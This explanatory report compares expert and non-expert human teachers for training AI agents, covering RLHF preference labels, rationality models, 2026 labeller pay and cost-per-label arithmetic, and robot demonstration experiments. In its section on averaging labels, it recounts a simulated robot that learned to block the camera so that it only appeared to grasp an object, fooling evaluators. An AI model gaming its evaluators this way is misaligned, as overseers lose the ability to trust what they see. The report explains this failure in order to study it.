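# Expert and non-expert human time in training AI agents

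## What do expert and non-expert teachers give an agent?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to complete a task, such as steering a robot arm, playing a video game or, if it is a language model, answering questions and operating software. Developers train agents partly on human demonstrations and partly on human judgments of their output. These teachers include physicians and programmers who charge by the hour, annotators without special knowledge of the subject, and members of the public who click a thumbs-up while using the finished product. The price of their time varies enormously. How much the choice of teacher affects what the agent learns depends on the task, the kind of help people give, and the kind of mistakes they make.

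### Showing and judging

A demonstration is a recorded example of a person doing the task, which pairs each situation with the action the person took. Behavioural cloning is supervised training on those pairs. The developer adjusts the agent to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which *Physical AI* (2026) describes formally as minimising the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. The method has no separate measure of success, so it trains the agent to copy the demonstrator's mistakes too. Even perfect imitation of imperfect demonstrations can therefore give poor results, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out.

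A preference label records which of two outputs or behaviours a person thinks is better. Because the label contains no instructions for doing the task, developers use it indirectly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs so that its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The agent then practises while the reward model scores its attempts in place of the person, and developers reinforce the attempts that score well.

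Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used both the demonstration and preference routes to train OpenAI's InstructGPT. One sample prompt was a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. On the demonstration route, a contractor writes the five ideas and the language model learns to reproduce that text. The team had about 13,000 prompts for this stage. On the preference route, the model generates several answers and the contractor ranks them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The team trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the language model generated answers to 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the team trained it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

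On the first route, the contractor's own ideas about careers set the standard. On the second, the model can produce a list that the contractor would never have written, as long as the contractor can recognize that it is better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls it a core intuition of the field that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. But this is an intuition, and it must hold less well when an answer's faults are hard to see. Lambert also notes that the winning answer may be incorrect, because it only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and sometimes all of them are wrong.

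### How reliable is a label?

People slip when they compare things, and the usual mathematical description of their slips is short. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, give it in this form, where U(i) is how good option i really is:

P(teacher prefers i to j) = exp(βU(i)) / [exp(βU(i)) + exp(βU(j))]

β is the teacher's rationality parameter. When β is 0, the teacher guesses. As β grows, the teacher picks the better option more reliably, and the remaining mistakes are mostly between options of similar quality.

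In the same paper, an apple has a utility of 8 and a banana a utility of 2. The gap is 6, so the formula simplifies to 1 / [1 + exp(−6β)]. Adding a pear worth 7 gives a hard comparison, apple against pear, as well as the easy one. The chances of a correct answer are as follows.

| β | Apple (8) over banana (2) | Apple (8) over pear (7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 62% |
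| 1 | 99.8% | 73% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 99.3% |

A teacher with a β of 1 almost never prefers the banana but gets the pear wrong more than a quarter of the time. An easy test would not distinguish this teacher from the one in the bottom row.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan's *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies this formula by assuming as little as possible about the person. Suppose we know only that their choices reach a certain average quality. Of all the patterns of choice that fit, the formula gives the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds no further assumptions. The quality level fixes β. The formula is meant as a sensible default, not as a description of how people think.

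The probability of each answer depends only on the product of β and the utility gap, so doubling every utility and halving β changes nothing. A developer therefore cannot tell from labels alone how reliable a teacher is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the developer also needs a calibration reward function, in effect some questions whose answers have a known worth. Developers commonly leave β at 1, which can be too high, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β does the most harm. In the fruit example, suppose the apple really is 6 points better and a teacher carelessly votes for the banana. Software that assumes a β of 1 gives that vote a chance of about 1 in 400, so the vote drastically changes its estimate of what each fruit is worth. With a β of 0.1 the chance is 35%, and the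 vote barely changes the estimate.

The plain formula also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap widens, but people can click the wrong button even when the choice is easy. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, accounted for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which means even a perfect judge would get 5% of easy questions wrong.

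Most deployed systems treat all their labels as coming from a single teacher with one β. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β vary with the person and the question, since someone can be reliable on one part of a task and unreliable on another. They define expertise as the ability to assess behaviour reliably, which is workable but much narrower than what most people mean by "expert".

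### Doing, judging and teaching

People often talk about three skills as if they were one: doing the task, judging how well someone else has done it, and teaching it. Teaching here means knowing what the learner needs and how the labelling tool works.

Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip using feedback from people who didn't need to be able to do one themselves. Nobody can demonstrate the flip by steering the robot's joints by hand, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the task as easy to judge, though hard to specify. The feedback consisted of about 900 comparisons between short clips and took less than an hour. The team also spent two hours writing a scoring formula for the backflip, which produced an uglier flip than the feedback did.

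Researchers have studied the same distinction in gymnastics. For *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges*, Pizzera and colleagues asked 35 judges, some of whom could perform the skill being judged, to mark videos of 21 gymnasts performing a vault. Judges with higher licences judged better. Experience of performing a skill also seems to affect where judges look. According to the review *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport*, judges who had performed vaults looked at the gymnasts' legs more than judges who had not. In *The relationship between the perceived movement quality and the kinematic pattern*, Mack, Schmidt and Heinen (2021) compared people who had mostly watched gymnastics, people who had performed it, and novices. The watchers' perception of movement quality correlated with that of both other groups, but there was no significant correlation between the performers' and the novices' perceptions.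 This fits the idea that watching and performing affect perception differently, though a missing correlation is weak evidence of a real difference.

People often overlook the skill of teaching. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. The contractors who labelled clips for Christiano and colleagues tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels beat one trained on the real score. The contractors probably didn't think of this as teaching, but they had supplied the intermediate steps that the agent was missing. In another task, the agent's progress became irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule, though that contractor may have judged every clip correctly. Demonstrations also take teaching skill, because a driver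 who never drifts out of the lane doesn't show the agent how to get back into it.

Whether a teacher counts as an expert depends on the skill in question. DeepMind (2017) credited the backflip to feedback from a non-expert when it announced the same work, but the paper states that the feedback came from its authors. They may have been laymen in gymnastics, but they understood how the learner worked about as well as anyone.

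### Whose time is it?

Domain experts have professional or proven skill in the subject of the task. Developers pay for their ability to do the task and to judge it. Experts are not necessarily good at labelling, however. An excellent surgeon may lack skill with the labelling tool or the patience to label carefully.

Crowdworkers are paid annotators whom developers recruit without requiring skill in the subject. Trained contractors have passed a selection test or work from detailed instructions, but they don't need a professional background either. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used a screening test to hire 40 contractors. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular language models, and buyer and vendor agree beforehand on long documents of instructions, corner cases and priorities. A contractor's label therefore reflects the judgement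 of whoever wrote the instructions as well as the contractor's own. Nobody outside the companies can say how much comes from each, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether such workers follow their instructions or their own values.

Ordinary users use the product for their own purposes, and the developer records their reactions, either as a thumbs-up or as a choice between two answers shown side by side. They have no training as labellers and no instructions, but they know what they wanted, which a contractor can only infer from the prompt. Lambert reproduces a choice that ChatGPT once offered him between two answers with almost the same content. The utility gap in the formula was close to zero, so a click there is close to random whatever the user's β.

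Real systems combine these sources. InstructGPT got most of its prompts from customers and its labels from contractors. Freedman and colleagues observe that annotation platforms mix crowdworkers with domain experts. The people who produce a set of labels are its annotator pool, and a pool can have problems that no individual's β describes.

### What averaging removes

The earlier teacher with a β of 0.1 prefers the apple to the banana 65% of the time. If three such teachers answer independently, their majority vote is right 71% of the time. This rises to 93% with 25 teachers and over 99% with 101. These mistakes are random error. They vary from person to person with no shared bias, so enough cheap labels will average them out.

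Suppose that 60% of the pool prefers the wrong option because something about it misleads people. This is shared error, a mistake that most of a pool makes in the same direction. Collecting more labels then makes the majority less likely to be right. A single label is right 40% of the time, the majority of 25 labels 15% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2%.

OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, but the robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object. It only appeared to be grasping the object, and the evaluators approved. More evaluators watching from the same camera would have had the same view. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

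The choice formula cannot represent this kind of systematic error. For any β of zero or more, it gives the better option at least half the votes. If 60% of labels favour the fake grasp, a reward model with β set to 1 can fit them only by scoring the fake about 0.4 points above the real one. More labels only make that estimate more precise, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent to fake the grasp. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) acknowledges that models of this type with a constant β leave out systematic biases in human judgement.

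Adjusting β, the parameter for how rational the teacher is assumed to be, partly addresses this problem. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that a β estimated from data can approximate many known biases well enough to improve what the agent learns. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β from one comparison to the next so that suspect labels count for less. This helps if other labels on the same matter are sound. If all the labelers have been misled in the same way, a lower β only weakens the push in the wrong direction, and somebody still has to know which labels to suspect.

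Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, while labels from AI models are low in noise and high in bias. That may well hold as a comparison, but human labels still contain some shared error. Lambert also lists human biases that pass into models, including a preference for long answers, certain formatting and flattery.

Teachers can disagree without either being wrong, as when one wants a brief answer and another wants a thorough one. Freedman and colleagues distinguish such differences in values from differences in expertise, and assume in their own work that all teachers want the same thing. Averaging conflicting values produces either the majority's preference or a compromise that suits nobody. For example, if half the demonstrators steer left around a tree and half steer right, the average path hits the tree. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that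 their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

A raw disagreement rate does not show why people disagree. Freedman and colleagues cite a range of 23% to 37% for how often annotators and researchers disagree in well-known RLHF projects, which could reflect carelessness, ignorance on one side, or taste. Asking the same person the same question twice exposes some of the random error. Giving both sides the information that one lacked exposes some of the ignorance, and any remaining disagreement may reflect a real difference in values. Shared error is the hardest to detect because people who make the same mistake agree with each other.

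## What does expert time cost, and when is it worth the price?

A physician who grades medical answers for an AI company earns about ten times as much per hour as someone who does simple annotation. The developer mainly gets fewer mistakes for the extra money. Whether that is a good deal depends on how long each label takes, how much of the work the developer has to discard, and whether the cheaper workers' mistakes would have averaged out anyway.

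### Pay rates in 2026

AI developers often recruit experts through intermediaries, and much of the public information about pay concerns one of them, Mercor. The San Francisco company hires professionals as contractors to write tasks and grade the output of AI models. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. In January, Angelo (2026) reported in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills,’* that Mercor's website claimed an average rate of $86 an hour. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* gives an average of $105. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article from after June, cites $111 from Mercor's page for experts and about $125 from its chief executive, Brendan Foody. The rise could come from better pay or from a larger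 share of physicians and lawyers among its contractors.

Rates for particular professions vary a great deal. PYMNTS, a business news site, relays some of the highest ones from Bloomberg.

| Work | Advertised rate per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Psychiatrist | up to $350 | CBS News |
| Physician | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
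| Finance expert | $60–180 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyer | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Poet | up to $150 | Mint |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Generalist checking AI search results | $50 | CBS News |
| Captioning and rating videos | up to $45 | Mint |
| Bilingual speaker | from $10 | Angelo |

Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell the labour and want applicants. An "up to" rate is what the best-qualified person might get, and an average over advertised jobs can differ a lot from an average over hours worked. Even the usual figure for the rest of the market comes from Mercor, which compiled data from the job sites Glassdoor, ZipRecruiter and Indeed and put average pay for AI trainers at $31 an hour and pay for simple tasks at $12 to $25.

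Deel, a hiring and payroll company, counted more than 70,000 AI trainers at over 600 organizations in its report on hiring in 2025. According to ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*, 30% of them earned $15 to $20 an hour, 19% earned $50 to $75, and 6% earned more than $100. Deel also has a commercial interest in this market, but its figures include low-paid trainers and suggest that few AI trainers earn Mercor's average. Some earn far less than advertised rates. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found a company offering €26 an hour or more to label data in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

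The developer pays more than the worker receives. According to its website, Mercor pays experts over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and its gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June. If the two figures describe the same period, a developer pays around $1.37 for every dollar of wages. At that ratio, an expert on $111 an hour costs the developer about $150. Foody also claims that AI developers want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with the rising averages.

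### From generalists to specialists

ChatGPT owes much of its fluency to thousands of workers at firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI, who wrote example replies and graded the chatbot's own. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on Mercor's contractors, says that chatbots trained on such grades were good at sounding clever but not reliable enough for much real work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, and a model can learn from that check by trial and error. Nobody has an equivalent check for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers started paying professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an output.

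xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the switch abruptly. In September 2025 it dismissed at least 500 people from the team that annotated data for its chatbot Grok, according to Parashuraman (2025), in *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports*. The Decoder adds that this was about a third of the team and that staff had to take skills tests just before the cuts. xAI told the people it dismissed that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions", as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reports. Parashuraman and The Decoder both rely on messages that Business Insider saw, so they don't confirm each other. But xAI itself announced the other half of the plan in public, a tenfold increase in specialist tutors for fields such as medicine and finance.

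It is less clear how far the plan got. Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes how xAI began the year by recruiting accountants, scientists and comedians, then suspended the hiring. Unnamed insiders at least partly blamed an overloaded personnel department and called the pause temporary. xAI had dismissed more tutors in March. The team still had hundreds of tutors in June, so the number of specialists could have grown tenfold only if there were very few to begin with.

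In the wider market, developers have added specialists but still use generalists. Experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. Mercor still advertises for generalists. One of its contractors, whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, started on a project writing ideal answers and detailed rubrics, which Mercor cancelled within days. Her next job was to grade a chatbot's conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English.

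### The price of one usable label

An hourly rate is only the start of the calculation. Suppose a worker earns w an hour and takes t hours, a reviewer earns v an hour and takes s hours, and the developer accepts a fraction a of the results. If everyone gets paid for rejected work, then

cost per usable label = (wt + vs) / a

Katya's rubric tasks each took several hours and then went to other workers for review. At $105 an hour, four hours of work and one hour of review cost $525. If the developer rejects one task in four, each usable task costs $700, or around $960 with the intermediary's share. For a generalist on $20 an hour who takes three minutes to choose between two chatbot replies, a usable label costs about $1.50 before the intermediary's share, assuming a minute of review and one label in ten discarded. The expert's hourly wage is about five times the generalist's, but a usable task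 costs more than 400 times as much as a usable label, mostly because it takes far more time.

A preference label covers one pair of answers, while a developer can apply a rubric to every answer the model gives to that task, usually by having another language model do the grading. Over 10,000 graded attempts, the $700 rubric costs 7 cents per attempt, plus the cost of running the grader. Ranking several answers at once also lowers the cost per comparison, because the labeller reads the prompt only once, but the pairs from one person's ranking provide less evidence than the same number of separate opinions. Developers pay no wages for clicks from their product's own users.

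The formula assumes that the developer pays for rejected work, but often the worker does. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, the pseudonymous essayist circe describes a friend, R, who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. R proposed a problem with a single definite answer. The model received the answer and tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. R marked the first wrong line and wrote a correct one, and the model tried again from there. A problem typically took three or four corrections, and other mathematicians had to approve it.

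The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half of R's tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. If reviews take as long as writing, the average is $37.50. R also earned nothing for a problem that the model solved quickly. If one hour in five goes on such problems, the average drops to $30, not counting two hours of unpaid onboarding. This is one person's account, but *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, also includes complaints about unpaid training and waiting for work.

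Paying only for accepted tasks shifts just part of the cost of rejection to workers, because the developer still has to review every task. In the rubric example, this lowers the cost of a usable task from $700 to $560. It also cuts the expert's effective wage from $105 to $79, and experts with better options may leave.

Better models also raise the price of this kind of label. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years. According to Dagens PS, he then gives them to the latest ChatGPT, which answers within half an hour. Each such problem takes hours of expert work and can't be sold. If a new model solves half the problems that the old one couldn't, an expert has to write twice as many to get the same number of usable ones.

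Developers can instead try to pay for less time per task. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over. This lowers the nominal price of a label, but people in a hurry probably make more mistakes, in which case the developer is paying for expertise it isn't getting. Mercor has caught some of its contractors saving time by using AI to critique the AI, which means paying a human rate for labels with an AI's errors. This is one reason the company makes contractors install time-tracking software.

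### Many cheap labels or one good one

Suppose now that a generalist and an expert need the same time for a comparison, and that the expert costs five times as much. The developer can have one expert label or the majority vote of five generalists. If each generalist is right with probability p and they err independently, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

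| Each person is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% | 21% |
| 55% | 59.3% | 65% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.1% | almost 100% |

Five generalists who are each right 70% of the time are a better purchase than an expert who is right 80% of the time. They are a worse purchase than an expert who is right 90% of the time, because matching that expert would take nine generalists. Generalists who are right 55% of the time are close to useless, because the developer would need around 160 of their votes to reach 90% accuracy. An expert with that accuracy could charge about 160 times a generalist's wage before the generalists became cheaper. The number of votes needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the distance between the generalists' accuracy and 50%, so small differences in skill near 50% matter much more than the percentages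 suggest.

All this assumes that the generalists make independent errors. If all five learned the same misconception at school and always err on the same questions, their majority is right 70% of the time, the same as any one of them, so the developer pays for five labels but gets only as much information as one would provide.

Partial overlap can be worse. Suppose 60% of the questions are straightforward, and each generalist gets them right 90% of the time. The other 40% contain something misleading, and each generalist gets those right only 40% of the time. Average accuracy is again 70%, but a majority of five is right on just 72% of the questions, compared with 83.7% in the table. With 101 votes, accuracy falls to 61%, because the majority is right on nearly all the straightforward questions but wrong on almost all the misleading ones, which a single generalist would get right 40% of the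 time.

If a developer tested generalists on questions with known answers, the difference between these pools would show up in the results for each question but not in the average. Expert labels are worth buying for questions on which most generalists give the same wrong answer, because collecting more generalist votes would not correct the error.

### More labels or more items?

Researchers studied this trade-off long before chatbots. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, had made it possible to collect thousands of labels for very little money. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) used it to relabel data that experts had already labelled. The five language tasks included rating the emotion in a headline and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The non-experts' combined labels agreed closely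 with the experts'. On the emotion task, an average of four non-expert labels per item matched the quality of one expert's label. Correcting for the habits of individual workers improved the results on two tasks.

That result gave crowdsourcing a good reputation, which it deserved for these tasks. But any fluent reader can tell whether a headline is sad. The study showed that non-experts can replace experts when the work mainly requires care. It did not show whether they can when the work requires specialist knowledge, as a question about a drug interaction does.

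In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) studied whether to spend a fixed budget on labelling many items once or fewer items several times. They found that repeated labelling can improve both the labels and the model trained on them, but not always. It helps most when labels are noisy and the items themselves are not free. Relabelling the items with the most uncertain labels generally worked better than relabelling everything.

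Buying several labels per item makes more sense when the items themselves are expensive, a cost that is easy to overlook. Suppose a label costs $1 and the developer has $1,650. If items are free, the developer can buy one label each for 1,650 items or five each for 330. With labels that are 70% accurate, there is usually a good case for the larger set, because training on many similar items averages out some of the errors. If each item costs $10 to prepare, the same money buys 150 items with one label or 110 with five, so giving up about a quarter of the items raises label accuracy from 70% to 83.7%. Hard test problems and long agent transcripts are much closer to the second case than headlines were, so the argument for several labels per item has become stronger. It also applies to labels from experts.

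### What mistakes reveal about quality

A majority vote is enough to decide which of two answers is better. But a reward model also has to score how much better it is, because training will trade one quality against another, such as a little more accuracy for much less clarity. A teacher's mistakes are useful for estimating the size of that difference.

Call the gap in quality between two answers Δ. Under the usual choice formula, a teacher with rationality parameter β picks the better one with probability p = 1/[1 + exp(−βΔ)]. After many comparisons the share of correct picks settles near p, and the developer can work back from p to Δ. How precisely depends first on how strongly p responds to a change in Δ. Differentiating gives a slope of βp(1 − p). It also depends on how much a single answer varies by chance, and the variance of one yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p). The information that one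 comparison carries about Δ is the squared slope divided by the variance:

I = [βp(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = β²p(1 − p)

The Fisher information, I, measures how much information one comparison provides about the quantity being estimated. After n comparisons, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(nI), so a teacher whose comparisons each provide twice the information needs half as many to reach the same standard error.

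A larger β raises one factor, β², but it also pushes p towards 1, which drives the other factor, p(1 − p), towards 0. The next table compares an expert whose β is 4 with a novice whose β is 1. The last two columns express the difference in money, assuming that both make 20 comparisons an hour, that the expert earns $100 an hour and the novice $20, and that the developer wants to estimate Δ with a standard error of 0.1.

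| Gap Δ | Expert right | Novice right | Expert's information | Novice's information | Cost with expert | Cost with novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 52.5% | 3.84 | 0.25 | $130 | $400 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 0.28 | 0.20 | $1,770 | $510 |
| 3 | 99.9994% | 95.3% | 0.0001 | 0.045 | $5.1 million | $2,200 |

When two answers are close in quality, the expert provides more information per dollar despite the higher wage. At a quality gap of 1, the expert still provides more information per comparison, but not five times as much, so the novice's information is cheaper. At a gap of 3, the expert picks the worse answer about once in 163,000 comparisons, so thousands of unanimous votes would show that the gap is large but not whether it is 3 or 30.

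With these wages, the break-even gap is about 0.62. If the expert costs ten times as much as the novice, the break-even gap falls to about 0.37. The expert's information advantage can never exceed 16 here, the square of the ratio between the two βs. A psychiatrist at $350 an hour costs 17.5 times as much as a $20-an-hour annotator, so by this measure the annotator would be the better buy at every gap. For a given gap Δ, information peaks when β is about 2.4/Δ, which describes a teacher who is right 92% of the time.

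In practice, a developer would not need to spend the $5.1 million. A developer who only needs to know which answer is better can ask the expert once, and one who needs the size of a large gap can break it into smaller ones. Suppose four other answers lie evenly between the two, making five steps of 0.6. The expert now makes occasional mistakes at every step, so about 2,050 comparisons in total give the same precision, for roughly $10,000. The novice is still cheaper at $2,200, but the difference is far smaller. Real datasets usually contain many answers of intermediate quality, so large gaps are already broken up to some extent without planning.

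### When a less rational teacher is more informative

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. In its example, option A is slightly better than option B. A perfectly rational teacher always picks A, so the learner finds out only that A is better. A somewhat less rational teacher occasionally picks B, which shows that the gap is small.

The paper describes the learner as a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Before each question, the software calculates how much an answer from each available teacher should improve that distribution on average, then asks the teacher with the highest expected improvement. Improvement means either a lower mean squared error or a lower log loss, which means that the distribution gives more probability to the true reward function.

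The most informative β depends on what the learner already knows. When the distribution is wide, or gives A and B equal chances of being better, a highly rational teacher is best, because one reliable answer rules out a large share of the possibilities. Once the learner is fairly certain which is better and only has to learn by how much, a less rational teacher is more useful. The paper also proves that the distribution converges on the true reward function after enough random questions, provided that the teachers' βs are positive and finite. Both conditions are needed because answers are guesses when β is 0 and show only which option is better when β is infinite.

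The team tested this in a simulation of restaurant recommendations. Each restaurant had cleanliness and spiciness scores from 1 to 10 and a yes or no for vegan food. The hidden reward function gave each of the three a weight between −10 and 10. The 21 simulated teachers had βs spaced evenly from 0 to 4. The team did 100 runs, each with new weights, and in each run the learner asked 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants. The team compared its method with always asking the most rational teacher, picking a teacher at random, and always asking one with a β of 1.

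Choosing the most informative teacher beat all three. This method tended to choose teachers with a high β, the equivalent of experts, early in a run and moved to less reliable teachers with a lower β as the run went on, as the theory predicts.

How far down the scale it should move depends on the units of reward, though. In this simulation, two restaurants that differ by 3 points of cleanliness, which has a weight of 5, differ by 15 in reward. With a gap that large, even a teacher with a β of 1 makes only about one mistake in three million, so only the least rational teachers on the list err often enough to reveal the gap's size. A simulation with smaller gaps would have favoured the rational teachers for longer. The experiment also put no price on anyone's time. If wages rose with β, the case for the less rational teachers would be stronger.

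The more serious limits are in the paper's assumptions, most of which it acknowledges. It assumes that the learner knows every teacher's β exactly. Labels alone don't separate β from the size of a gap, so a real developer has to test novices on questions with known gaps before learning anything about new gaps from their mistakes. Someone, probably an expert, has to supply those known gaps.

The teachers in the simulation also share the same values, so every disagreement is a mistake. Each teacher has the same β for every question. That is reasonable for restaurants but not for medicine, where an intelligent layperson might have a β of 1 when judging whether an answer is clear and 0.1 when judging whether the dose is correct. At a gap of 1, a β of 0.1 yields an information value of 0.0025, less than a hundredth of what the expert with a β of 4 provides. On questions like the dose, the psychiatrist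 at $350 an hour then provides more information per dollar than the $20 annotator.

Finally, the simulated teachers have no systematic bias. Novices' mistakes are informative only if they are random and most frequent on close calls. If novices share an error, as the evaluators of the robot's fake grasp did, the learner infers a false gap between the options. The agent will then train on that false gap, so the cheap labels cost the developer more than the novices' wages.

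## What does an agent learn from expert demonstrations, and what from novice ones?

A demonstration supplies the behaviour itself, whereas a preference label can only record which of the agent's own behaviours someone preferred. Behavioural cloning therefore copies far more of the teacher, including habits unrelated to the task.

### How habits carry over

Suppose someone steers a robot arm by remote control to put a can in a bin. Many times a second, the software records the camera image, the arm's position and the operator's command. Where the recordings show different commands in similar situations, the agent learns roughly how often each one occurred. If the operator closes the gripper too early one time in five, the agent tends to do the same.

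The agent copies hesitation too. Suppose the operator stops above the can for 20 recorded moments to judge the distance, then lowers the arm. The 21 moments look almost identical, and in 20 of them the command is to stay still. An agent that sees only the present moment and always picks the most probable command will never lower the arm. The operator's decision to move depended partly on how long the pause had lasted, which the agent can't see. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, list this reliance on the past among the ways human demonstrations differ from machine-generated ones.

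An operator's strategy can also depend on information that the agent lacks. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an operator who can see objects hidden from the robot's camera. If the operator steers around such an object, the detour looks arbitrary to the agent.

The recordings also contain only the situations that the operator got into. With a skilled operator, that range is narrow.

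### Compounding error

A skilled operator rarely makes mistakes, so their demonstrations show the agent little about how to recover from them. The agent copies the operator imperfectly and drifts slightly from the recorded path. It has fewer relevant examples there, so its next action is likely to be worse and take it further away, a problem called compounding error.

In a simplified case, an agent makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 and has never seen a recovery, so every step from the first mistake onwards is wasted. It wastes 4.9 steps on average in a task of 100 steps, and 18.8, nearly four times as many, in a task of 200. If it could recover immediately, it would waste an average of only 0.1 steps in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

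Hejna and colleagues use a bound from earlier work that describes the same effect:

D(agent's situations, demonstrator's situations) ≤ (1/T) Σ (T − t) × E[D(agent's action, demonstrator's action)]

Here T is the number of steps in the task, the sum runs over every step t, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The factor T − t is the number of steps left, so in a 100-step task, a difference at step 10 counts nine times as much as the same difference at step 90.

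The average E on the right is taken over the situations that the agent reaches, but cloning reduces the difference only in the situations that the demonstrator reached. An agent can therefore match every recording almost perfectly without learning what to do a few centimetres to the left of the recorded positions.

In *Give Me an Example Like This*, Hou and Eiben (2024) used a path-planning program as a near-optimal demonstrator for three simulated navigation tasks, in which the agent had to reach a goal without hitting anything. Behavioural cloning on 60 of the program's demonstrations solved none of the tasks, so near-optimal demonstrations were not enough, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

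Novices' demonstrations show how to recover from mistakes, which the expert's recordings don't. For example, a novice controlling a robot arm might bump the rim of the bin and then correct the arm's position. But an agent trained by behavior cloning learns to copy the bump as well as the correction. A skilled operator who deliberately starts from bad positions would be a better source of such examples, though this takes some understanding of what the agent is missing.

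### Six operators and a square nut

Mandlekar and colleagues measured how much an operator's skill matters. One experienced person remotely controlled a simulated robot to record 200 demonstrations of each task. For a second dataset, six people recorded 50 each: two experienced operators (the "better" group), two adequate ones ("okay") and two inexperienced ones ("worse"). In Square, one of the harder tasks, the robot had to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod.

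The team trained one agent that saw only the present moment and another with a recurrent neural network, which gives it a memory of recent moments. The table shows how often each completed the Square task.

| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two worse | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Two okay | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Two better | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 28.7% | 55.3% |
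| Worse and better | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Okay and better | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| All six | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One proficient operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better ones cut the first agent's success rate from 58.7% to 46.7% but raised the second's from 66.0% to 73.3%. A developer who finds that cheap novice demonstrations lower an agent's success rate might therefore do better to change the model than to replace the operators.

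Even when the agent had memory, 200 demonstrations from the four less skilled operators produced a worse agent on this task than 100 from the two better ones. The less skilled operators also took longer over each demonstration, so the gap per paid hour was even larger. But paying extra for skill would have gained almost nothing on the easier task of moving a can between bins, where the agent with memory reached 98.7% with the 200 weaker demonstrations and 99.3% with the 100 better ones.

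The last row is harder to interpret. One proficient operator's 200 demonstrations gave better results than 200 from the four people in the okay and better groups, but greater skill and a single consistent style could each explain the difference. The success rates are also somewhat inflated, because the team tested each agent repeatedly during training and reported its best result, averaged over three training runs.

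In this experiment, "expert" means only that an operator was practiced with the remote control, since everyone involved knew how to put a nut on a rod. A developer can supply that practice much more cheaply than it could supply a medical degree.

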